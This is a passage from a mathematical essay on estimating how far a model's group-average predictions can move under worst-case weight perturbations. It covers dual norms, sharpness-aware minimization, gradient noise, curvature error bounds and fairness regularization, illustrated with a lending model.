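Every weight with a nonzero slope moves by the full radius, however small the slope, because each term $g_i\varepsilon_i$ is at most $\rho|g_i|$ and reaches that maximum only at $\varepsilon_i = \rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The gradient determines only the direction of the move. A weight with zero slope could move anywhere in the ball without affecting the result, and by the usual convention that $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$, it stays where it is.

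For the limit $p \to 1$ it helps to rewrite the size of each entry as

$$|\varepsilon^*_i| = \rho\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

As $q$ grows, $\|g\|_q$ approaches the largest slope. For every other weight, the ratio stays below 1 and its growing power tends to 0, so the whole radius goes to the most sensitive weight. In the table, this weight already gets almost all of the radius at $p=1.1$. If several weights tie for the largest slope, the limit divides the radius equally among them, although any other division among them would give the same estimate.

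In the plane of weight changes, points with the same value of $g^\top\varepsilon$ lie on a straight line. If this line slides in the direction of $g$, the last point where it touches the ball is $\varepsilon^*$. This is a corner for the $L_1$ diamond and the $L_\infty$ square, and the point on the edge in the direction of the gradient for the $L_2$ disc. The estimates increase with $p$ because the balls grow with $p$, so the increase is no reason to prefer one norm over another.

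These worst-case directions are all very unusual. In a model with a million weights, a random change of $L_2$ length $\rho$ typically moves the linearized average by about a thousandth of $\rho\|g\|_2$, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In the worst direction, they all add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, draw the same contrast between random and adversarial changes to an image. The first-order estimate is therefore very conservative if the weight change that matches the shift points in an arbitrary direction, but not if it lines up with $g$.

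### The same step in other methods

Researchers applied this formula to a model's inputs before they applied it to its weights. To find a fast way to fool image classifiers, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept the weights fixed and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They then moved every pixel by the same small amount, each in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the $p=\infty$ solution, which they named the fast gradient sign method. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. They explained that small changes add up across the inputs. If a linear score has $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, a step of $\eta$ in every input can change the score by $\eta m n$.

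Goodfellow and colleagues note that for logistic regression, the sign step is the exact worst case in the $L_\infty$ ball. The loss depends on the input only through a linear score and always rises as that score gets worse, so the perturbation that worsens the score most also raises the loss most. The same is true of weights if there is only one applicant. For a single score $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$, the formula finds the exact maximizer, although $\rho\|g\|_q$ is still only an estimate of how far the score rises. With several different applicants, the formula generally doesn't find the exact maximizer, because the slopes of their scores change at different rates as the weights move, which changes the best direction.

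Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, extended the sign method to every $p$. Their derivation uses Lagrange multipliers instead of Hölder's inequality, and their formula looks slightly different:

$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\left(\frac{|\nabla_x L|}{\|\nabla_x L\|_q}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}.$$

Since $1/(p-1) = q-1$, it is the same solution with the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs in place of $g$. Their separate formula for $p=1$ mistakenly leaves out the absolute value and the sign. For $g = (0.3, -0.4)$, it would move the first weight up by 0.1 and give 0.03 instead of 0.04.

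Foret and colleagues then applied the step to weights in SAM, with the training loss $L$ as the function to maximize:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \rho\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\theta L)\,\frac{|\nabla_\theta L|^{q-1}}{\left(\|\nabla_\theta L\|_q^q\right)^{1/p}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues replace $L$ with a group's average prediction and keep everything else the same. Later versions of SAM have mostly kept the gradient step too. According to *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), the standard way to approximate the maximum is still to take one or a few steps up the gradient, because solving for it exactly takes too much computation.

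### Computing the estimate

A *backward pass* is the procedure that neural-network software uses to find the slope of a single number with respect to every weight at once. This makes the calculation short:

1. Take a batch of records from one group.
2. Run the model on them and average its outputs.
3. Run one backward pass from that average to get the gradient $g$.
4. Multiply $\|g\|_q$ by $\rho$ to get the first-order estimate.
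5. To get the weight change itself, put $g$ into the formula for $\varepsilon^*$.

The lender then repeats these steps for the other group. Unlike SAM, the calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, so a lender can run it on applicants whose loans have not yet come due. It takes one forward and one backward pass per group, plus some arithmetic on the list of slopes. The gradient doesn't depend on the radius or the norm, so trying another radius only means multiplying by a different number, and trying another norm only means repeating step 4.

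One more forward pass, with the weights at $\theta+\varepsilon^*$, gives the actual change in $F$ at that point. Since $\varepsilon^*$ is in the ball, the exact worst-case change is at least this large. If the actual change exceeds the first-order estimate, the estimate is too low. The estimate may be too low even if the actual change doesn't exceed it, because another perturbation in the ball could change $F$ more.

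Training against the worst case takes more computation because it also needs a gradient at the changed weights. SAM therefore uses two backward passes per update, and Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many epochs for a fair comparison. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, avoid the extra backward pass by taking the weight change from a moving average of gradients.

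### Averaging before or after the maximum

Steps 2 and 3 average the outputs first and then find the single weight change that is worst for the average. If we instead found the worst change for each record and then averaged the results, the average of the individual gradient norms would replace the norm of the average gradient. The result is never smaller, because a shared weight change can't move any record's output further than the worst change for that record. The same argument holds for the exact maxima, without the linear approximation.

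The size of the difference depends on how much the gradients of different records cancel. Take the model $\sigma(wx+b)$ again, with $w=1$, $b=0$ and half the population at each of $x=1$ and $x=-1$. The gradient, listing $w$ first, is (0.197, 0.197) for a record at $x=1$ and (−0.197, 0.197) for a record at $x=-1$. Each has length 0.278. Increasing $w$ raises the predictions at $x=1$ and lowers those at $x=-1$ by the same amount, so the average gradient is (0, 0.197), which has length 0.197.

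Without the bias $b$, the cancellation is complete and the average prediction is 0.5 for every $w$. Both the first-order estimate and the exact worst-case change are therefore zero for a ball of any size. But each record's own score can still move by about $0.197\rho$, and raising the share at $x=1$ from 50% to 60% still raises the average by 0.046. A large enough radius would make the per-record average cover this shift, but no radius would make the group estimate cover it.

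Maximizing record by record solves only part of the problem. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) works out the case of a linear classifier. The worst weight change for record $i$ lowers its margin, which is how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary, by $\rho\|x_i\|_2$. Unlike the group estimate $\rho\|\mu\|_2$, this amount isn't zero just because the inputs average to zero. But, like the group estimate, it doesn't depend on the weights $w$.

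Whether to average the gradients before or after taking the norm depends on what can vary separately. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues average the norms of individual gradients, which is right for their problem because an attacker can alter each image differently. A model has only one set of weights, so for a change to the weights, it is correct to average the gradients first. This order would be wrong for a data shift in which every record moves differently.

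Groups can also either share one weight change or each have their own. Jiang and colleagues find the worst change for each group separately and add the results. Suppose the two groups' gradients are (0.3, −0.4) and (0.3, −0.3), and the weight change is limited to an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.1. The groups' estimates are then 0.050 and 0.042, for a total of 0.092. A single weight change acting on both groups could alter the difference between their averages by at most $0.1 \times \|(0, -0.1)\|_2 = 0.01$, because the two averages mostly rise and fall together. Separate changes still make sense, since a new population can differ in one group and not the other.

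In SAM, the order of maximizing and averaging affects how well the trained model performs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared a version that finds one worst weight change for the whole training set with a version that finds a separate one for each batch of 128 images. Only the small-batch version substantially improved accuracy on new images. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) shows that, for a small radius and learning rate, maximizing over the full dataset leads training to reduce the curvature of the loss in its worst direction, while maximizing for one record at a time reduces the average curvature over all directions. These results concern the loss and don't establish which order would do more for a group's average prediction.

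### Noise in the estimated norm

In practice a developer often computes $g$ from a batch instead of the whole group. The batch gradient $\hat g$ is then the true gradient plus the average of the sampled records' random deviations from it. The typical size of this error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of records in the batch, as *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives. If one samples without replacement from a group of $N$ records, the exact result from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) simplifies to

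$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|_2^2 = \frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\Gamma}{B},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the average squared distance between a single record's gradient and $g$. The error disappears when the batch contains the whole group.

The errors in $\hat g$ average out to zero over many batches, but the errors in its norm do not. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, prove for independently drawn records that

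$$\|g\|_2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\|g\|_2^2 + \frac{\Gamma}{B}} .$$

The estimated norm is therefore too high on average. In the model without a bias, the true gradient is zero. But a batch of 100 records rarely has exactly 50 at $x=1$ and 50 at $x=-1$, so the estimated norm averages about 0.016. With one record per batch, it is always 0.197, which is also the average norm of the individual gradients. Reducing the batch size gradually shifts the calculation from averaging first to maximizing first.

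Luo and colleagues show that the expected norm grows as the batch shrinks if the gradients follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. The weaker claim that the expected norm never falls as the batch shrinks needs no such assumption. This is because the gradient of a batch of $B+1$ records is the average of the $B+1$ gradients from leaving out each record in turn, and the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

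Although the error tends to be upward, the norm from any one batch can still be too low to serve as an upper bound. Noise also turns the weight change away from the worst direction for the group, so part of $\varepsilon^*$ fits peculiarities of the batch, a problem that *VASSO* (2025) describes in SAM. To first order, such a change moves the whole group's average by less than $\rho\|g\|_q$, even when the batch estimate of that movement is larger.

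The noise can also distort comparisons between groups. If a batch of 128 applicants contains 115 from one group and 13 from the other, the error in the smaller group's gradient is about three times as large, assuming individual gradients vary equally in both groups. The smaller group will then tend to look more sensitive even if the true gradients are identical.

Luo and colleagues argue that small batches help SAM because this noise adds a penalty on how much individual gradients vary. *VASSO* disputes this because smaller batches didn't always help in its experiments. So it is unclear whether a developer who trains with the penalty should try to remove the noise.

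When measuring a finished model, a developer can avoid the upward bias that comes from averaging the norms of separate batch gradients. They can add up the gradients of every record in the group, batch by batch, divide by the number of records to get the average gradient $g$, and take the norm once at the end. This needs only one pass through the data, the same as averaging the batch norms. If a full pass takes too much compute and $p=2$, they can instead draw two independent batches and take the dot product of their average gradients. The expected value of this dot product is exactly $\|g\|_2^2$, although a single pair can give a negative number.

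## What the linear approximation misses in the worst case

Even when the gradient $g$ is computed from every record in a group, and so has no sampling noise, $\rho\|g\|_q$ is exact only for the linearized problem. The largest change in $F$ itself can be higher or lower. How large this difference can be depends on the curvature of $F$ inside the weight ball.

### A limit on the error

Taylor's theorem gives an exact form for everything the linear approximation leaves out. If $F$ is twice differentiable, then for every weight change $\varepsilon$ there is a point on the line between $\theta$ and $\theta+\varepsilon$ whose Hessian $H'$ satisfies

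$$F(\theta+\varepsilon)-F(\theta) = g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H'\varepsilon .$$

Suppose the curvature is bounded by some number $\beta$, meaning that $|\varepsilon^\top H'\varepsilon| \le \beta\|\varepsilon\|_p^2$ for every $\varepsilon$ and for the Hessian $H'$ at every point in the ball. Then the absolute value of the last term is at most $\beta\rho^2/2$.

Let $W$ be the exact worst-case change and $E = \rho\|g\|_q$ the first-order estimate. For any weight change in the ball,

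$$|F(\theta+\varepsilon)-F(\theta)| \;\le\; |g^\top\varepsilon| + \tfrac12\beta\rho^2 \;\le\; E + \tfrac12\beta\rho^2 ,$$

so $W$ is at most $E + \beta\rho^2/2$. At the first-order maximizer $\varepsilon^*$, where $g^\top\varepsilon^* = E$, the average rises by at least $E - \beta\rho^2/2$, so $W$ is at least that much. Together,

$$|W - E| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\beta\rho^2 .$$

The true worst case can therefore exceed the estimate $E$. The sum $E + \beta\rho^2/2$ is an upper bound on it, but computing this bound requires a valid $\beta$. The Hessian at the current weights doesn't give one, because the curvature may be greater elsewhere in the ball.

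For the lending model, a valid $\beta$ is easy to find because the second derivative of the logistic function never exceeds 0.0962 in absolute value. For an $L_2$ ball, each applicant's contribution to $\beta$ is at most 0.0962 times the squared length of the vector that multiplies the weights, which is (1, 0) for 56% of applicants and (1, 1) for the rest. This gives $\beta = 0.0962 \times (0.56 \times 1 + 0.44 \times 2) \approx 0.139$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the upper bound is 0.0229 and the true worst case is 0.0225. At $\rho = 0.2$, they are 0.0471 and 0.0457. A deep network has no such simple formula for its second derivatives, and finding a valid $\beta$ for one is a problem for the methods that certify bounds.

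Dividing the error by the estimate shows when the estimate is good:

$$\frac{|W-E|}{E} \;\le\; \frac{\beta\rho}{2\|g\|_q}.$$

Halving the radius halves this limit, but the ball must still be large enough to cover the shift. If $\rho$ equals the first-order required radius $|\Delta|/\|g\|_q$, the limit on the relative error becomes $\beta|\Delta|/(2\|g\|_q^2)$, which is about 5% for the lender's move to New York. Because the gradient norm is squared, a model with half the gradient norm and the same $\beta$ has four times the limit, even though its smaller first-order estimate makes it look more stable.

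Jiang and colleagues found that their method's advantage shrank as they strengthened an artificial shift. They attribute this to the Taylor expansion, which they describe as "effective with mild distribution shifts". I think this explanation is incomplete, because the error limit $\beta\rho^2/2$ depends on the radius $\rho$ and not on the shift. If the shift grows while $\rho$ stays fixed, the estimate is as close to the worst case as before, and the bound fails because the ball is too small to cover the shift. Curvature becomes a bigger problem only if the developer increases $\rho$ to compensate.

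### A worst case almost perpendicular to the gradient

In the lending model, the estimate is within 3% of the truth. It can be much further off when the gradient is small and the curvature is large in some other direction. Take two weights, an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.1, and

$$g = (0.01,\ 0), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad F(\theta+\varepsilon) - F(\theta) = 0.01\,\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2^2 .$$

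The first-order estimate is largest at $(0.1, 0)$, where it equals 0.001. The true maximum lies on the boundary of the ball, where $\varepsilon_2^2 = 0.01 - \varepsilon_1^2$. The change in $F$ there is $0.01\varepsilon_1 + 0.01 - \varepsilon_1^2$, which is largest at $\varepsilon_1 = 0.005$, where it equals 0.010025, about ten times the estimate. The worst-case perturbations are approximately $(0.005, \pm 0.0999)$, each at an angle of about 87 degrees to the gradient.

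The developer won't find the problem by evaluating the model at the first-order maximizer, because the average rises there by exactly 0.001, as estimated. Taking more steps up the gradient doesn't help either, because the gradient at every point on that line still points along the first weight.

How wrong the estimate is depends on the radius:

| $\rho$ | First-order estimate | Exact worst-case change |
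|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000125 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.002525 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.010025 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.040025 |

Up to a radius of 0.005, moving along the gradient is the worst case, and the estimate is exact. Beyond that, the exact value is $\rho^2 + 0.000025$, which grows quadratically with the radius, while the estimate grows only linearly. At $\rho = 0.1$, the actual error is 0.009025, close to the limit of 0.01 given by $\beta = 2$.

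### Why the absolute value matters

If the curvature has the opposite sign, the change in $F$ is $0.01\,\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2^2$. Any movement in the second weight now lowers the average, so the largest rise is 0.001, at $(0.1, 0)$. The largest fall is 0.010025, at $\varepsilon_1 = -0.005$ and $\varepsilon_2 \approx \pm 0.0999$. Even an exact search for the largest rise would miss 90% of the worst-case change.

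Jiang and colleagues penalize only the largest *rise* and justify dropping the absolute value by the symmetry of the weight ball and the local linearity of the network. Because the linearity is an approximation, this step holds only approximately. They write it with an "approximately equal" sign for one group, but as a plain inequality for the other group and in the final bound on the target parity gap. That final inequality doesn't follow, even if the ball covers the shift and a developer computes the largest rise exactly.

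The largest rise and the largest fall each lie within $\beta\rho^2/2$ of the first-order estimate, so they can differ by at most $\beta\rho^2$. Any method that takes curvature into account therefore needs to search for both and keep the larger.

### Solving the quadratic model exactly

A natural improvement is to keep the second-order term and maximize

$$q(\varepsilon) = g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon \qquad\text{over}\qquad \|\varepsilon\|_2 \le \rho .$$

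This is the *trust-region problem*, which comes from optimization methods that trust a quadratic model only within a certain distance. It has an exact solution even when $F$ curves up in some directions and down in others. Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, set out the conditions for SAM's loss, and the same conditions apply to $F$. A weight change $\varepsilon$ in the ball is a maximizer exactly when some number $\mu$ satisfies

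$$(\mu I - H)\,\varepsilon = g, \qquad \mu \ge \lambda_1, \qquad \mu \ge 0, \qquad \mu\,(\|\varepsilon\|_2 - \rho) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_1$ is the top eigenvalue of $H$, meaning its greatest upward curvature in any direction. The last condition means that either $\varepsilon$ uses the whole radius or $\mu$ is zero.

To see that these conditions are enough, compare $\varepsilon$ with any other change $\varepsilon + d$ in the ball. The first condition gives $g + H\varepsilon = \mu\varepsilon$, and some rearranging leads to

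$$q(\varepsilon + d) - q(\varepsilon) = \tfrac12\,\mu\left(\|\varepsilon+d\|_2^2 - \|\varepsilon\|_2^2\right) - \tfrac12\, d^\top(\mu I - H)\,d .$$

The first term on the right can't be positive, because either $\mu$ is zero or $\varepsilon$ already has the greatest length allowed. The second can't be positive either, because $\mu$ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of $H$. So no other change in the ball does better than $\varepsilon$.

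If $H$ is zero, the solution reduces to $\rho\,g/\|g\|_2$, with $\mu = \|g\|_2/\rho$. Otherwise, the solution divides the part of the gradient along each eigenvector of $H$ by $\mu$ minus that eigenvector's eigenvalue. This enlarges the parts along directions of strong upward curvature relative to the rest. Suppose the example above had gradient $(0.01, 0.001)$ and its original $H$. Then $\mu \approx 2.010$, and the solution multiplies the first entry of the gradient by about 0.5 and the second by about 100. The worst weight change is $(0.005, 0.0999)$, almost entirely in the weight with the smaller slope.

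The original gradient, $(0.01, 0)$, gives what is known in optimization as the *hard case*, because it has no component along the eigenvector with the top eigenvalue, 2. Any $\mu$ above 2 gives a change shorter than 0.005, which is too short to reach the boundary of the ball. At $\mu = 2$, the equation for the first weight gives $\varepsilon_1 = 0.005$, and the equation for the second becomes $0 \times \varepsilon_2 = 0$, which holds for any $\varepsilon_2$. The boundary then fixes the size of $\varepsilon_2$ but not its sign, which gives the two maximizers found earlier.

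Replacing $g$ and $H$ with $-g$ and $-H$ and solving again gives the largest fall. For the lender, the fall is the worse direction. Under the quadratic model, it is 0.0225 for $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.0457 for $\rho = 0.2$, both within 0.0001 of the exact worst case.

A large network's $H$ is too big to store, but software can compute the product of $H$ with any vector in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute a gradient. A developer could therefore search for an approximate solution on a finished model. Repeating the search at every training step would take a lot of computation, and Huang and colleagues don't attempt it.

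The quadratic solution is still not an upper bound on the change in $F$, because the curvature can vary within the ball. In an extreme case, the saturated model from the discussion of required radii, $\sigma(wx+b)$ with $w = 10$ and $b = 0$, needs a ball of radius 6.1 to cover its shift of 0.100. At that radius, the first-order estimate is 0.0003 and the exact maximum of the quadratic model is only about 0.001. Both are far too small because the slope and curvature at the current weights are tiny and don't reflect the steep part of the sigmoid.

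### Other norms

The exact solution requires the ball to be round. For the $L_\infty$ ball, the quadratic problem is *NP-hard*, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of weights unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

An example with three weights shows why the worst case is hard to compute. Suppose $g = 0$ and the change in $F$ is $-(\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3)$, with each weight free to move by up to 0.1. Each pair of weights adds 0.01 to the average prediction if the two move the full 0.1 in opposite directions, and subtracts 0.01 if they move that far in the same direction. Three weights can't all move opposite to one another, so at best two pairs add 0.01 each and the third subtracts 0.01, for a total increase of 0.01. With many weights, the problem includes the NP-hard problem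 of dividing the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them.

When the diagonal entries of $H$ are zero and $g = 0$, as here, the function is linear in each weight separately. Some corner of the ball is therefore a maximizer, as *On $\ell_p$-Gaussian-Grothendieck problem* (2020) notes, but a ball in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners. If $H$ has no positive eigenvalues, the largest rise is easy to find but the largest fall can be hard to find, and finding the largest absolute change requires both.

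Even approximating the maximum can be hard. For norms with $p$ between 2 and infinity, the best guaranteed approximation factor is the square of a constant $\gamma_p$, and improving on it is also NP-hard, according to *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025). For $p = 4$, the factor is about 1.73. For $p = 1$, *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) describes an exhaustive search that comes within a factor of $m/(m-1)$ of the maximum in about $n^m$ steps. For a model with a million weights, coming within 10% would take around $10^{66}$ steps.

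These results are about worst-case matrices, and the Hessian of a real model may be easier. But they rule out a general formula for the second-order problem that is as easy to compute as $\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ is for the first-order one. With a million weights and the same $\rho$, changing from the $L_2$ ball to the $L_\infty$ ball can also multiply the curvature term by up to a million, compared with up to a thousand for the first-order estimate.

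### Evidence from training losses

Most of what researchers know about the error of the gradient step comes from work on SAM and the training loss, a much less favourable setting for a linear approximation. The gradient of the loss is zero at an ordinary minimum, so the worst-case rise there comes entirely from curvature. For a small $L_2$ ball, this rise is about $\lambda_1\rho^2/2$, where $\lambda_1$ is now the top eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss.

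Training doesn't drive the gradient of $F$ to zero in this way, so the linear term usually dominates when the radius is small enough. The quantities to compare are $\|g\|_q$ and $\beta\rho/2$, and either can be larger.

*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* shows how misleading the gradient direction can be near a minimum of the loss. The paper compares *worst-direction sharpness*, the largest rise in the loss within the ball, with *ascent-direction sharpness*, the rise after a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient. Both have the same first-order term, $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. But as the radius shrinks, minimizing worst-direction sharpness favours minima where the Hessian has the smallest top eigenvalue, while minimizing ascent-direction sharpness favours minima where it has the smallest bottom non-zero eigenvalue.

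Suppose a loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The worst-direction sharpness at the minimum is $50\rho^2$. If the weights move a tiny distance from the minimum along the flatter direction, the gradient also points along that direction, so a step of length $\rho$ up the gradient raises the loss by only about $0.5\rho^2$. An optimizer that minimizes ascent-direction sharpness can therefore stay at such points, where the steep direction has no effect on the measured sharpness.

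In practice SAM avoids this outcome, but its derivation doesn't explain why. SAM's update makes a separate approximation by ignoring how the perturbation changes as the weights change. The paper proves that, with full-batch gradients and small step sizes, this update gradually turns the gradient until it nearly lines up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian, so the gradient step points in roughly the worst direction. But the proof relies on the weights settling near a set of minima of the loss. Nobody trains a model to minimize its average prediction, so we have no reason from this theorem to expect the gradient of $F$ to line up with the worst curvature of $F$.

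*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* plotted the loss of several image classifiers during training, over the plane containing the gradient at the current weights, $g_0$, and the gradient after one step of gradient ascent, $g_1$. The highest loss nearby was often well away from the direction of $g_0$. Moving from the current weights along $g_1$ came closer to it, at least for larger distances, but the approximation was still rough, and its quality varied a lot during training. In a simulation on a two-dimensional test function, using the gradient after more steps could make the direction worse.

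The paper supports the advantage of $g_1$ with a proposition. If the Hessian of the loss is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction) and $g_1$ is not parallel to $g_0$, then beyond some distance the loss is higher along $g_1$ than along $g_0$, and some combination of the two gradients does better still. The reason is that, to first order in the step,

$$g_1 = g_0 + \rho\,\frac{H g_0}{\|g_0\|_2},$$

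and multiplying by $H$ enlarges the parts of the gradient with the most curvature. The proof has a gap, though. It drops a remainder that is negligible only for *short* distances, while the result requires the distance to be long enough for the second-order term to dominate. The proposition is therefore safe for a quadratic loss, but not for every smooth loss.

The same trick can work for an average prediction. In the example with $g = (0.01, 0.001)$, a step of length 0.1 along the gradient raises the average by 0.0011. The gradient at the end of that step is $(0.01, 0.0209)$, and a step of length 0.1 from the original weights in this new direction raises the average by 0.0087. The quadratic maximum is 0.0101, so one extra gradient recovers most of what the first step missed. In the hard case, $g_1$ equals $g_0$, so the trick gains nothing. Any search like this gives only a lower bound on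 the worst case.

A more accurate search may make little difference to the trained model. The paper's method, XSAM, tests 20 to 40 directions in the plane once per pass through the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it raised the accuracy of one standard network from 80.93% to 81.24%.

Huang and colleagues measured the curvature directly for the same kind of network and images. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian of the test loss was 366 after ordinary training and 201 after SAM. At the SAM radius they used, 0.2, a quadratic model with an eigenvalue of 201 gives a rise in loss of $\tfrac12 \times 201 \times 0.2^2 \approx 4.0$. For comparison, a classifier that gives all 100 classes equal probability has a loss of 4.6. The gradient would need a length of about 20 for the first-order term to contribute as much. I wouldn't trust a quadratic model over such a large rise either,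 but the calculation shows that second-order effects can be large at a typical SAM radius.

Huang and colleagues' own method keeps the gradient direction within each block of layers but divides the radius among the blocks differently. SAM gives each block a share in proportion to its current gradient length, while their method uses a running average of squared gradients as a stand-in for curvature that takes little compute. They don't present this as a solution to the second-order problem. The method lowered the top eigenvalue slightly further, to 193, but raised the average of the top 50 from 52.5 to 55.2.

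None of these measurements gives the curvature of an average prediction, and one can't simply read it off the curvature of the loss. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, explain why. For one record, let $z$ be the model's raw output before any final squashing, and $J$ the gradient of $z$ with respect to the weights. With a single output, the Hessian of the loss $L$ splits into two parts:

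$$\nabla^2_\theta L = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z^2}\,JJ^\top + \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\nabla^2_\theta z .$$

The first part often contributes the large eigenvalues, and it would be there even if the raw output were linear in the weights. Only the second part contains the model's own curvature, $\nabla^2_\theta z$, and its multiplier goes to zero as the model fits the data. A network can therefore have a sharply curved loss and a nearly linear raw output. When the fit is perfect, the Hessian of the loss does not depend on $\nabla^2_\theta z$ at all, so the raw output can also be much more curved than the loss suggests.

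### When the linear estimate is accurate

There is a theoretical reason to expect some raw outputs to be nearly linear. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, study the Hessian of the model's output instead of the loss. Their simplest case is a network with one input $x$ and one layer of $m$ hidden units,

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\phi(w_i x),$$

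where $\phi$ is a smooth activation function and each $v_i$ is fixed at $1$ or $-1$. Each weight $w_i$ affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is zero except on the diagonal, where its entries are $v_i\phi''(w_ix)\,x^2/\sqrt m$. The greatest curvature in any direction is the largest of these entries, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The squared length of the gradient is the average of $x^2\phi'(w_ix)^2$ over the units, which doesn't shrink. Making the network 100 times wider therefore cuts the ratio of curvature to slope by a factor of about 10.

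Liu and colleagues extend this to deep networks. Their result holds with high probability over the random starting weights, throughout an $L_2$ ball of any fixed radius around them. In these networks $\beta/\|g\|_2$ tends to zero as the width grows, so the first-order estimate approaches the exact worst case. The same holds for a prediction averaged over records unless their gradients nearly cancel, because the curvature of the average is at most the largest curvature for any one record.

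But the result requires the last layer to be linear, and a classifier usually passes its raw output through a logistic function. If $f = \sigma(z)$, then

$$\nabla^2_\theta f = \sigma''(z)\,JJ^\top + \sigma'(z)\,\nabla^2_\theta z .$$

Making a model wider removes the second term but not the first. The lending model already has only the first term, because its raw score is exactly linear in the weights and all of its curvature comes from the logistic function. For a very wide classifier, the calculation that gave $\beta = 0.139$ for the lender gives approximately 0.0962 times the average squared length of $J$. The linear estimate is then good if the radius is small enough that no applicant's raw score can move far along the logistic curve.

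Liu and colleagues confirmed the difference on an artificial dataset of 60 points in three classes. They trained networks with between 30 and a million hidden units and measured how much the dot products between different records' gradients changed during training. These dot products would stay constant in a model that is linear in its weights. With a linear output, the change shrank towards zero as the width grew. With a softmax output, which extends the logistic function to several classes, the change remained large at every width. A single narrow layer also prevented an otherwise wide network from becoming linear.

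A lender could avoid the curvature of the logistic function by averaging raw scores instead of probabilities, which would make the first-order estimate exact in the lending model. But the estimate would then bound only the change in the average raw score, and two groups with equal average raw scores can have very different average probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues use a three-layer network with 50 hidden units, which is far from the wide limit. Its units are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and return a positive input unchanged, and this makes $\beta$ hard to measure in practice. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Dauphin and colleagues point out that software also sets the second derivative to zero at the jump, so the computed Hessian leaves out the curvature that comes from units switching on and off.

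For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$ and its output for a record is $\max(0, \theta - t)$, where the thresholds $t$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large population. The average prediction is then $\theta^2/2$, and its second derivative is 1. Software that computes the Hessian by averaging the records' second derivatives returns 0, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the first-order estimate is exact. At $\theta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that estimate is 0.010, but the exact worst-case change is 0.015.

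## Training a model to make the bound small

Jiang and colleagues use the weight ball mainly to train models. They add the worst-case changes to the quantity that training minimizes, so that the model ends up with weights where those changes are small. They call this *robust fairness regularization* (RFR). The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}}(\theta) + \lambda\Big(|F_0(\theta)-F_1(\theta)| + \sum_{a\in\{0,1\}}\Big[\max_{\|\varepsilon_a\|_p\le\rho}F_a(\theta+\varepsilon_a) - F_a(\theta)\Big]\Big).$$

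Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}}$ is the classification loss, which is low when the model predicts the outcomes well. The large bracket contains the parity gap on the source and the largest rise in each group's average prediction. If the ball covers the shift, and the largest falls are no bigger than the largest rises, the bracket is an upper bound on the target gap. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to lower the bracket. The source gap is needed because the other terms only limit how far each average can move, and two averages that don't move can still be far apart.

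One update has four steps:

1. Run the model on a batch and compute the gradients of the classification loss and the source gap.
2. For each group, compute the gradient $g_a$ of its average prediction and put it into the dual-norm formula to get $\varepsilon_a^*$.
3. Temporarily change the weights to $\theta+\varepsilon_a^*$, run the model on that group's records again, and compute the gradient of the average there.
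4. Go back to $\theta$, combine the gradients, and take an ordinary training step.

Jiang and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes for steps 2 and 3. They also point out that the method doesn't work for decision trees, which have split points instead of continuous weights. That excludes gradient boosting, which had the most even approval rates in the mortgage experiment by Singh, Varshney and colleagues.

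### Differentiating a maximum

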